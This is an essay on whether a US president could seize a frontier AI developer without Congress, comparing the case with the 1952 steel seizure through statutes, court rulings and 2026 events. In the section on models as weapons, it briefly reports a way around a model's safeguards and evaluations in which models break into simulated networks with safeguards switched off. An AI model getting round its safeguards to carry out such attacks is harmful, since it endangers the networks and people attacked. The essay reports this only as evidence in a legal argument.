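# Seizing a frontier AI developer without Congress: how the case differs from the 1952 steel seizure

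## The steel seizure and what a frontier AI developer consists of

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability. The government seizes private property when it takes possession or operating control of it. The leading precedent on whether a US president could seize a frontier AI developer without an act of Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Harry Truman could not take over most of the country's steel mills on his own authority, even though American troops fighting in Korea needed the steel.

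### The seizure of the mills

The case grew out of ordinary wage bargaining. Contracts between the steel companies and their union, the United Steelworkers of America, were due to expire on 31 December 1951, and on 18 December the union gave notice that it would strike. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute, and Truman referred it to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body trying to hold down wartime inflation. The board recommended a pay rise, but the companies refused to grant it unless they could raise steel prices by more than the government would allow. On 4 April 1952 the union called a nationwide strike, to begin at one minute past midnight on 9 April.

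Truman issued Executive Order 10340 a few hours before the deadline. In its preamble he cited the fighting in Korea, the need for steel in nearly all weapons and the demands of the atomic energy programme. He directed the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and operate them. Sawyer called on the presidents of the companies to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Under the order they went on collecting and spending money in their companies' names, existing obligations stayed in force, and the companies could still pay dividends. Sawyer was to return each plant once he judged that national defence no longer required holding it and that it would run effectively afterwards.

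The same people therefore went on making the same steel day to day. But the companies lost the final say on wages, because the order let Sawyer set the terms of employment. This was one reason the steelworkers supported the seizure.

Truman reported his action to Congress the next morning and again on 21 April, but Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and on 30 April a federal trial judge, David Pine, issued an injunction that barred Sawyer from keeping the mills. An appeals court suspended the injunction the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard argument on 12 and 13 May, and upheld the injunction on 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure. Truman returned the mills at once.

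Government lawyers argued that the courts did not need to stop the seizure or decide whether it was constitutional, because the companies could sue for money afterwards if it was unlawful. The Court disagreed. Its earlier decisions had cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials had taken unlawfully, and the damage that government operation would do to a going business was hard, perhaps impossible, to measure.

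### Inherent power and the justices' answers

Inherent power is authority that a president claims directly from the Constitution, without an act of Congress. Truman's lawyers relied on it because no statute authorised the seizure. Two statutes let the president take private property under certain conditions, but the lawyers admitted that the government had not met those conditions. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. The lawyers called its procedure for taking property "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labour law, would have allowed Truman to seek a court order postponing the strike for up to 80 days. Congress had passed that act over his veto, and his administration blamed the companies for the crisis, not the union.

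That left the Constitution, which does not explicitly give the president the power to seize factories. The government's lawyers argued that this power followed from the grant of "executive Power", the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the command of the armed forces, taken together.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. Congress had not granted it, and in 1947 had voted down an amendment that would have allowed seizures of this kind. The president's command of the military did not supply it either, because keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a task for legislators. Black's main argument was that executing a law means carrying out a policy Congress has chosen, in the manner Congress has prescribed, whereas Truman's order carried out his own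 policy in a manner he had prescribed himself. The order even had the form of a statute, since it gave reasons, set rules and authorised an official to write more rules. Truman was therefore making law, and the Constitution gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress, "in both good and bad times". On this reasoning, it makes no difference how grave the emergency is or that earlier presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission.

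Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion but added one of his own, which later courts have relied on heavily. He thought that a president's power rises and falls with its relation to the will of Congress, and he sorted cases into three categories, a grouping he himself called somewhat over-simplified:

1. A president who acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress has the most power, because he can add everything Congress may delegate to whatever he holds in his own right. Anyone who challenges a seizure of this sort carries a heavy burden.
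2. A president who acts where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The silence of Congress may in practice invite him to act, and the result is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
3. A president who acts against the express or implied will of Congress has his power "at its lowest ebb". He keeps only his own constitutional powers, less any that Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold him only by holding that Congress may not legislate on the matter at all.

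Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already covered the subject with three statutory policies, and Truman had invoked none of them. To supply its own needs, the government could seize a plant that failed to fill compulsory government orders, or condemn facilities (acquire them by compulsory purchase). To protect the general economy from a strike, it could use the Taft-Hartley procedure, which did not allow seizure.

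The other justices in the majority wrote separately. Felix Frankfurter relied on the fact that Congress had authorised seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits, and had knowingly withheld the power in 1947. William Douglas reasoned that a seizure is a taking of private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, and that only Congress can authorise one because it controls federal spending. Harold Burton found it decisive that Congress had prescribed procedures for this type of emergency and had not included seizure. Tom Clark, who agreed with the result but did not join Black's opinion, held that Truman had to follow the methods Congress had provided, though he thought a president might have independent power in a grave emergency where Congress had provided none. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Truman was carrying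 out Congress's own arms and anti-inflation programmes and keeping matters steady until Congress could act, as several of his predecessors had done.

Five justices supported Black's opinion for the Court, but only Black and Douglas reasoned in a way that would have produced the same result whatever Congress had done before. Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton and Clark all gave weight to the fact that Congress had already dealt with the subject. Frankfurter also declined to comment on two situations, a field with no relevant legislation and a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. A president who wanted to seize an AI developer would look for a legal argument in the opinions of these four justices.

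### The parts of a frontier AI developer

The property to be seized in 1952 was physical, including furnaces, rolling mills, stocks of ore and the land under them. An AI developer also depends on heavy equipment, but its most valuable product is a set of files containing the model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

The long computation that produces the weights is called a training run. A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using billions or sometimes trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Engineers feed in text from a huge collection, a fragment at a time. For each fragment, the chips compute the model's prediction, measure how far it was from the words that actually followed, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce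 the error. Thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months, and the weights gradually come to reflect regularities in the text, including grammar, facts and ways of reasoning. In shorter rounds of training that follow, the developer rewards answers that people or automated checks rate highly. Those rounds strongly influence how the finished model responds to users and what it refuses to do. The run uses a great deal of electricity and computing time, but the saved weights fit on a small number of disks.

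The files would be of limited use to a government that wanted to build the next model. For that it would need the training code, the data, the tests engineers use to judge a model's progress, and people who know how to use them. In the blog essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of one of these companies, takes the comparison with steel seriously. Like a steelmaker, an AI developer controls land, buildings and power supplies, and it turns raw inputs into a more valuable product through an energy-intensive process. The main difference, in jhallard's account, is that nobody has a reliable recipe for training a model. Researchers choose settings by judgement and sometimes by luck. Some experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and some large runs disappoint for reasons that take long investigation to find.

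Much of what a developer knows is therefore tacit knowledge, know-how that people use in practice but have not written down. jhallard points out that a government cannot seize and transfer this knowledge, and that the people who hold it can leave. The essay offers one insider's judgement from early 2026 and no measurements. But even if its estimate of how few people matter is wrong, a seizure order can reach documents but not know-how that engineers have never written down.

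Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models, is the part of the business most like a steel mill, but the developer often does not own it. Anthropic rents capacity under long contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, based on the company's stock-market filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, a figure that probably includes purchase commitments that are not leases. On either count, a government that took over Anthropic would acquire hundreds of billions of dollars in payment commitments to other companies, and would depend on those companies to keep the machines running.

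Finally, the government could take the shares that carry control. If a company has one class of stock, whoever owns most of the shares controls it. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) gives the example of a firm with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could take the whole firm for $200 million, or take 51 per cent for $102 million and still choose its directors. The large AI companies have separated control from ownership, so control could cost even less. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26 per cent of the stock but appoints the entire board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold a class of shares with ten votes each, so taking control of DeepMind through shares would also mean taking control of Google.

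Anthropic has gone furthest in separating control from economic ownership. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust holds the Class T shares, which elect a majority of the board. A single Class F share, issued to a company that the co-founders set up, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Neither class has any claim on Anthropic's profits or assets. Porcaro concludes that the government might seize just these controlling shares and owe far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list, though a court might well be sceptical of such a novel method. Mowshowitz notes from the same filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust, so holding the Class T shares alone would not give secure control.

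A low price would not solve the president's constitutional problem. Douglas argued in 1952 that the branch that pays for a taking must authorise it, and his argument applies whatever the seizure costs. Porcaro also notes that shareholders could cite *Youngstown* to argue that the president needed Congress's approval.

### Mills and models compared

| | Steel mills, 1952 | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
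| What the government seizes | Plants, equipment and other company property | Some combination of weights, training code, data, compute contracts and controlling shares |
| Where it is | At fixed industrial sites | In files on servers, often in other companies' data centres; in employees' heads; in a register of shareholders |
| Whether anyone can copy it | No | Weights, code and data: yes, exactly. Know-how: only by teaching it. Chips: no |
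| Who must cooperate | Managers, who stayed on under protest, and steelworkers, who supported the seizure | Researchers and engineers, managers, and the owners of rented data centres |
| What the government wants | Continued output | Continued output, access on its own terms, secrecy or a halt |
| What giving it back means | Returning possession of the plant | Returning control, and also recovering or deleting every copy that officials made or passed on |

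The steelworkers supported Truman and walked out within minutes of Judge Pine's ruling against him. A president who seized an AI developer could not count on the same support from its researchers, some of whom chose their employer because of its views on safety or military use.

The row on what the government wants affects the legal analysis most. Truman had one aim, to keep the mills running, and every provision of his order served it. A president who moved against an AI developer might have any of four aims. He might want the company to keep running, for instance if it were about to fail while government agencies depended on its models. He might want it to drop its restrictions on how the military uses a model. He might want it to keep weights or a dangerous capability from reaching an adversary. Or he might want it to stop a training run. For the last two, an order to the company could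 be enough, without the government taking possession of anything.

Seizing a model might also not be enough to make it do what the government wants. In a hypothetical dispute that jhallard describes, the Pentagon obtains Anthropic's newest model and finds that it refuses some military requests. Because training built the refusals into the weights, officials must go back to the company and demand a retrained version. A government with the files, enough chips and skilled staff could try to retrain the model itself, but it would need some of the people a seizure might drive away. Truman's officials did not face this problem, because the steel companies had not built restrictions into their furnaces.

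For reasons like these, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalisation as a matter of degree, from reporting duties and safety tests to outright seizure. The issues are who has custody of a model, who decides on its release, who may use it and who has the final say.

The government had already moved some way along that range by late 2026. In February the Department of War threatened to use the DPA to change Anthropic's terms of service, then designated the company a supply chain risk. In June the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. President Trump also floated partial government ownership of AI companies that month, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In October the column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for full nationalisation of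 what it described as a weapon of mass destruction.

If a president ordered a seizure without Congress, his lawyers would have to distinguish the case from *Youngstown*, and the company's lawyers would have to show a court what the order had taken and how to undo it. This raises the questions of whether the claim of inherent power is stronger for a frontier AI developer than it was for the steel mills, and whether such a company is harder to seize lawfully than a mill.

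## What Congress has already said about seizing or directing AI companies

When a president claims inherent power, a court weighs the claim against what Congress has done on the same subject. Justices Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton and Clark all reasoned this way in 1952. A president who seized a frontier AI developer would start with a stronger claim than Truman's only if the statutes restricted him less.

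The statutes weakened Truman's case because Congress had rejected a seizure power in 1947 and had provided other procedures. Congress has never voted on whether a president may seize an AI company. But it has given presidents several ways to direct companies in any industry, and one of them can end in seizure.

### The Defense Production Act

Three of the DPA's seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I contains the powers to compel companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two of these powers. The first lets the government require companies to fill its orders before others. An AI developer would have to serve the Pentagon's requests first, using the same model everyone else uses. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.

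The other power goes much further. It lets the president require a company to accept and perform a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has documented that they have hardly used it since. A company that disobeys an order under Title I risks criminal penalties.

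Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material to civilians, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. Title I also does not let the government take possession of a company or run it. The developer would keep its managers and shareholders, but it would have to accept the government as a customer.

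Title III lets the government fund production that national defence needs, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, instead of ordering it. A president could use it to support a developer that was about to fail, but the sums are small by the industry's standards. The fund behind Title III can carry over at most $750 million a year in uncommitted money, while Anthropic alone hoped to list at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

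Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to order AI companies to report on their training runs, their security and the results of tests in which staff tried to make models misbehave. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that he went too far, because the act exists to secure the supply of goods for defence and his order dealt with wider social harms. But Mehra accepts that the text plausibly supports the order, because it lets the president collect information to study what American industry can do. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it. Even on the broadest reading, Title VII would let officials inspect a developer's records but not take its model weights for their own use.

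As passed in 1950, Title II of the DPA let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities for national defence if the need was immediate, no other source would do, and he had tried to get them on fair terms. The government had to pay just compensation. This is the procedure that Truman's lawyers called too cumbersome. Congress let Title II expire on 30 June 1953, as the Korean War was ending, so a president can no longer requisition anything under the DPA.

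The surviving titles also expire. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, most of the act was due to lapse on 30 September. Congress has since extended it by only ten weeks, to 11 December 2026, through section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and that it took effect in early September. The act was therefore still in force in October, when Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

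On 5 December the DPA was six days from expiring. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that senators expected another stopgap funding bill lasting until February or March. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) described a Senate plan to combine the stopgap with the annual defence bill in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. A new stopgap would extend the DPA only if it included a clause doing so, as the September law did.

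Congress may also narrow the act. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031 but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio offered the same measure as an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the House text of the defence bill. The limit would be modest, since the president declares national emergencies himself, but enacting it would show that Congress had recently considered how far presidents should be able to compel companies and had moved towards giving them less power.

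If the DPA lapsed, the president would not automatically gain power. Mehra recounts that Congress let the act lapse in 1990, just before the Gulf War, and that President George H. W. Bush replaced some of its provisions by executive order. His order cited other statutes, including the plant-seizure section of the Selective Service Act, rather than relying on inherent power alone.

### The threat against Anthropic

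The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows where Title I becomes uncertain. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

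Rozenshtein's analysis, published the next day, depends on what exactly the government would demand. If it demanded the existing model without the contractual restrictions, its lawyers would argue that the product was the same, with the same weights and abilities, and that only the terms of sale had changed. The text gives this argument real support because the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers Claude to nobody without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though neither side is certain to win.

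The government might instead demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the refusals built into the weights. That looks much more like ordering a new product, and it is unclear whether the DPA lets the president require a company to make something it does not already make. Some agencies have said it does. Baker responds that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The Commerce Department's regulations support him in part, because by default a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply. Government lawyers could point to the act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. A court might be reluctant to accept that argument, especially because forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question.

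Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders to support their own jurisdiction. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests, reasoning that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The DPA is a stronger basis than the All Writs Act, because Congress wrote it to compel companies. But the judge's reasoning resembles the majority's in *Youngstown*, and it would apply more strongly to a president who had no statute to rely on.

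The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a DPA order but instead designated it a supply chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors on Pentagon work. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two approaches contradict each other, because a DPA order assumes that a product is essential to national defence, while the designation treats the same product as a danger to it. A company fighting a seizure could cite that contradiction if the president claimed that the country could not do without its model.

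Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because officials had relied on two legal designations. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of them (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found sufficient grounds for treating Claude's continued use in Pentagon systems as a security risk covered by law (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

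Neither ruling settles what the DPA allows, and neither concerns inherent power. The September decision does show how much a statute helps the government, because Congress had made security risk the test and two of three judges accepted the Pentagon's assessment of that risk. A president acting without Congress could not count on that deference, because the court would first have to decide whether he had the power to act at all.

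### The statute that still allows seizure

Congress has left one route to seizing a plant in the Selective Service Act of 1948, best known for the military draft. Section 18 lets the president place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. He must tell the company that he is ordering under this section. The company must then give the order the priority he sets and fill it by his deadline.

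The president may take immediate possession of the company's plant, and operate it to produce what the government needs, only after the company refuses or fails to fill the order, to produce the kind or quality of goods ordered, or to supply them at a reasonable price. The government must pay fair compensation. An older provision, from 1916, also requires a refusal first and gives a similar power over plants that can make military supplies, in wartime or when war is imminent.

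Jackson had section 18 in mind in 1952 when he listed the procedures that Truman had ignored. The section did not cover the steel dispute, in which Truman expected a strike to stop production but the companies had not refused a government order.

A frontier AI developer might refuse a government order, giving a president a ground for seizure that Truman lacked. If the Pentagon ordered a version of Claude that did not refuse certain military requests and Anthropic delivered the ordinary version, officials could claim that the company had failed to produce the kind of article ordered, and that Congress had therefore permitted the president to seize its facilities. On that reading, he would be in Jackson's first category, where his power is greatest.

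That argument has several weak points. The section covers "articles or materials", which describes a shell casing better than a set of files or a service that runs on remote computers. Congress must have authorised the purchase exclusively for the armed forces, which might exclude a commercial model that millions of people use, although a copy made for a military network would come closer. A seizure would cover the company's plant and facilities, but a developer may rent much of its computing equipment from others. The company could also comply with an order under section 18 while challenging it in court, which would leave the president with no refusal to justify a seizure. Charlie Bullock, an analyst whom Rozenshtein cites, expected Anthropic to respond to a DPA order this way, obeying under protest and suing at once.

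Section 18 therefore supports the company's case as well as the government's. Congress allowed seizure for military supplies, but only after a company had refused an order. A president who seized the company on his own authority, without first placing an order, would have to explain why he had ignored the one procedure still available, much as Truman did.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Most economic sanctions rest on this law.

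Large AI developers have foreign customers and investors, so the president could probably find some foreign interest in their property. He could then use IEEPA to block the sale of a stake to a foreign fund or freeze a transaction that would send weights abroad. But the power to block or prohibit dealings in property does not let him take the property over and run it. IEEPA allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack. Even then, it covers only property belonging to foreign persons, organisations or countries that the president finds took part, which would exclude an American company's weights.

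In February 2026 the Supreme Court made broad readings of IEEPA harder to defend when it held 6–3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the act's power to regulate imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. Rozenshtein treats the decision as an application of the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear wording from Congress before reading an old or general statute to grant a power of vast economic importance. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on that doctrine. The other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text, which weakens the government's position further because the argument for tariffs failed even without the special rule.

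The administration conceded in that case that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. It relied entirely on the statute, and the tariffs fell when that argument failed. A president who tried to read IEEPA as authorizing the seizure of an AI company would face the same risk, because the text does not mention taking possession of an American business or operating it. If that reading failed, he would have to claim inherent power to seize the company, and the administration's lawyers made no such claim for the tariffs.

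### Silence or an occupied field

The statutes give a president useful powers over AI developers but only a narrow and conditional right to seize them. Beyond that right, the president's lawyers would argue that Congress has been silent, which would put a seizure in Jackson's middle category, while the company's lawyers would argue that Congress has refused the power, which would put it in the lowest.

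The argument that Congress has been silent begins with how little of the law concerns AI. Congress wrote the DPA and the Selective Service Act for factories, and neither deals with a product that officials could copy in minutes or that might be dangerous in itself. The 1947 vote concerned strikes. When Title II lapsed in 1953, Congress was winding down Korean War controls, not deciding what a later president should do about AI. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which upheld presidential orders that settled claims against Iran, the Supreme Court warned against treating every failure to grant a power as disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security, because Congress cannot foresee every situation a president may face.

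The company would answer that the relevant subject is seizure, whatever the industry. Jackson defined it that way in 1952, when he wrote that Congress had not left the seizure of private property "an open field". On that definition, it does not matter that the statutes don't mention AI. The plant-seizure section covers any facility that can produce what the armed forces need, and Title I covers services as well as goods. The government has also treated the DPA as covering AI, since the Biden administration used it to require reporting and the Trump administration threatened to use it against Anthropic. The government would therefore struggle to argue in court that Congress had never dealt with the industry.

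The lapse of Title II is the hardest piece of evidence to interpret. Congress let the power expire in 1953 rather than voting it down, and a power can expire simply because nobody defends it. But Congress has since extended the rest of the DPA many times without restoring requisition, including in September 2026, just over six months after the threat to Anthropic had started a public argument about the act's reach over AI. Still, section 2004 of that stopgap changed only a date, in a law full of unrelated extensions, so it would be a stretch to read a decision about AI into it.

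The better argument depends on why the president acts. If he wants a model for the military on his own terms, the company has the stronger case, because Congress has provided priority orders, compelled contracts, allocation and, after a refusal, seizure. A president who bypassed all of them would be close to Truman's position. If he wants to rescue a failing developer, Title III offers loans and purchases, with limits that a seizure would evade.

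The president has a better argument that Congress has been silent if he wants to prevent something. None of the statutes described here clearly lets him stop an American company from training a dangerous model at home. Export-control law deals with sending technology to foreigners, and the DPA is about getting things made, so a president who ordered a halt could fairly say that Congress had not dealt with the problem. This gap is much weaker support for taking the company over, because a court would want to know why officials also needed to run the business if an order would be enough.

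### Frankfurter's argument from practice

Even where Congress has been silent, past practice may matter. Frankfurter thought that if presidents had long exercised a power without interruption, with Congress's knowledge and without challenge, that practice could be treated as a gloss on the Constitution's grant of "executive Power." His model was *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915), which upheld a president's withdrawal of public land from private claims. Presidents had made 252 such withdrawals over 80 years, and Congress had known about them and not objected.

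Frankfurter then looked for a similar record of seizures but found none. Franklin Roosevelt had seized 12 plants or businesses before Congress gave him express authority in 1943. Frankfurter set aside three because existing law authorised them, and six more because they came after Congress declared war in December 1941. He considered the remaining three, all within six months, too few and too brief to show how the branches understood the Constitution.

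A president who seized an AI developer would have an even thinner record. Biden's reporting order rested on the Defense Production Act and lasted little more than a year. The Pentagon threatened to use the same act in February 2026, and when it moved against Anthropic it chose designations that Congress had authorised. A company could cite this record as evidence of the opposite practice, in which presidents who want something from AI developers rely on statutes.

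Frankfurter's argument allows an established custom to add to the president's power, but there is no such custom of seizing AI developers. The president's lawyers might fairly reply that the technology is too new for one to exist, so its absence proves little. Even so, without a custom the president can rely only on the text of the Constitution and acts of Congress. The lawyers could still point out that Frankfurter left open the case of a short seizure that ends unless Congress approves it. That case would fit a president who took control of a developer for a few weeks and asked Congress to decide, whereas Truman's order had no end date.

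### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stricter state laws in place.

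Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

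The proposals have little legal weight unless enacted. A court would not treat a bill that has never come to a vote as a decision by Congress, and any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The president could cite the three proposals to show that Congress knows about the danger and has not yet acted, and the company could cite them to show that Congress is working on it.

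If any of the three bills became law, a president could block a dangerous model with Congress's authority, and under the SAFE AI Act he could also cap the growth of capabilities. He would not need inherent power for either. If he seized the company instead, he would face a statute written for frontier AI that authorized inspection, approval and blocking but not seizure. The company would be in a legal position very close to that of the steel companies in 1952, and the president would lose his best argument, that Congress had never considered the problem.

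During the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, the president could claim that Congress had recognised the danger but had not yet given him a working tool against it. The company would reply that Congress had chosen the delay, and that a president who could not wait should ask Congress to shorten it. Congress could settle the point in advance by stating in the Act whether its procedures are the only ones available or leave the president's other powers untouched.

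## The argument that frontier AI is a weapon under the Commander in Chief's control

A president who could not rely on a statute would have to find the power to seize an AI developer in the Constitution itself. Truman's lawyers pointed to the clause that makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy of the United States", and they lost. A later president could answer that the clause fits an AI developer better than a steelmaker, because other companies had to turn steel into weapons, whereas a frontier model can attack a computer network itself. His lawyers might set out the argument like this:

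1. The president commands the armed forces.
2. Command of the armed forces includes control of decisive weapons, meaning those that could settle a war.
3. Frontier AI is a decisive weapon, while steel was only an input to weapons.
4. The president may therefore control the development of frontier AI without an act of Congress.

Nobody disputes that the president commands the armed forces. The rest of the argument depends on what frontier AI models can do and what the president's power as Commander in Chief covers.

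Some officials already describe the models as weapons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by saying that a way around Fable's safeguards had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also reports Anthropic's reply that a tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could find too.

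### What the models of 2026 can do in a cyberattack

Anthropic supplied some of the best evidence for the weapon argument. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The company said, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that it had no plans to release this model generally but hoped to offer others of the same class once it could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave selected companies and organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals, in three tiers of access.

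The Cairo Review argued that by holding the model back, Anthropic had conceded the main premise behind state control, which is that some abilities are too consequential to release like ordinary products. It also cited reports that the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign signals intelligence, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

The size of Mythos Preview's advance depends on which skill is measured. An attacker must find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner does not want. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, assessed the two skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and compared the model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with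 a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

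The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole cyberattack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that took 32 steps to overrun. The testers estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The network was weakly protected and had no active defenders, and the testers had given the model access to the network and told it to attack.

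That test was soon out of date. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a network with stronger security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported medians of 15.4 hours and $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The testers had switched off the safeguards that limit public users, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) added that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

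Criminals' use of AI in the same period looked less dramatic. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A week later, on the day of the Zero Energy results, the NCSC gave a stronger warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because in November the agency was describing attackers who combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, whereas the December test showed what a leading model could do with its safeguards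 off.

A president's lawyers could therefore argue, with good evidence, that a frontier model can do the work of a cyber weapon. It would be harder to show that the weapon is decisive, because a simulated company with nobody watching is a much easier target than a rival state's military networks, and no test so far has involved such networks. Controlling one developer would also leave similar tools in other hands. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concluded in June that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer thought it possible to confine powerful hacking abilities to benign users. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so seizing Anthropic or OpenAI would not take those models away from attackers.

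### The same model in civilian use

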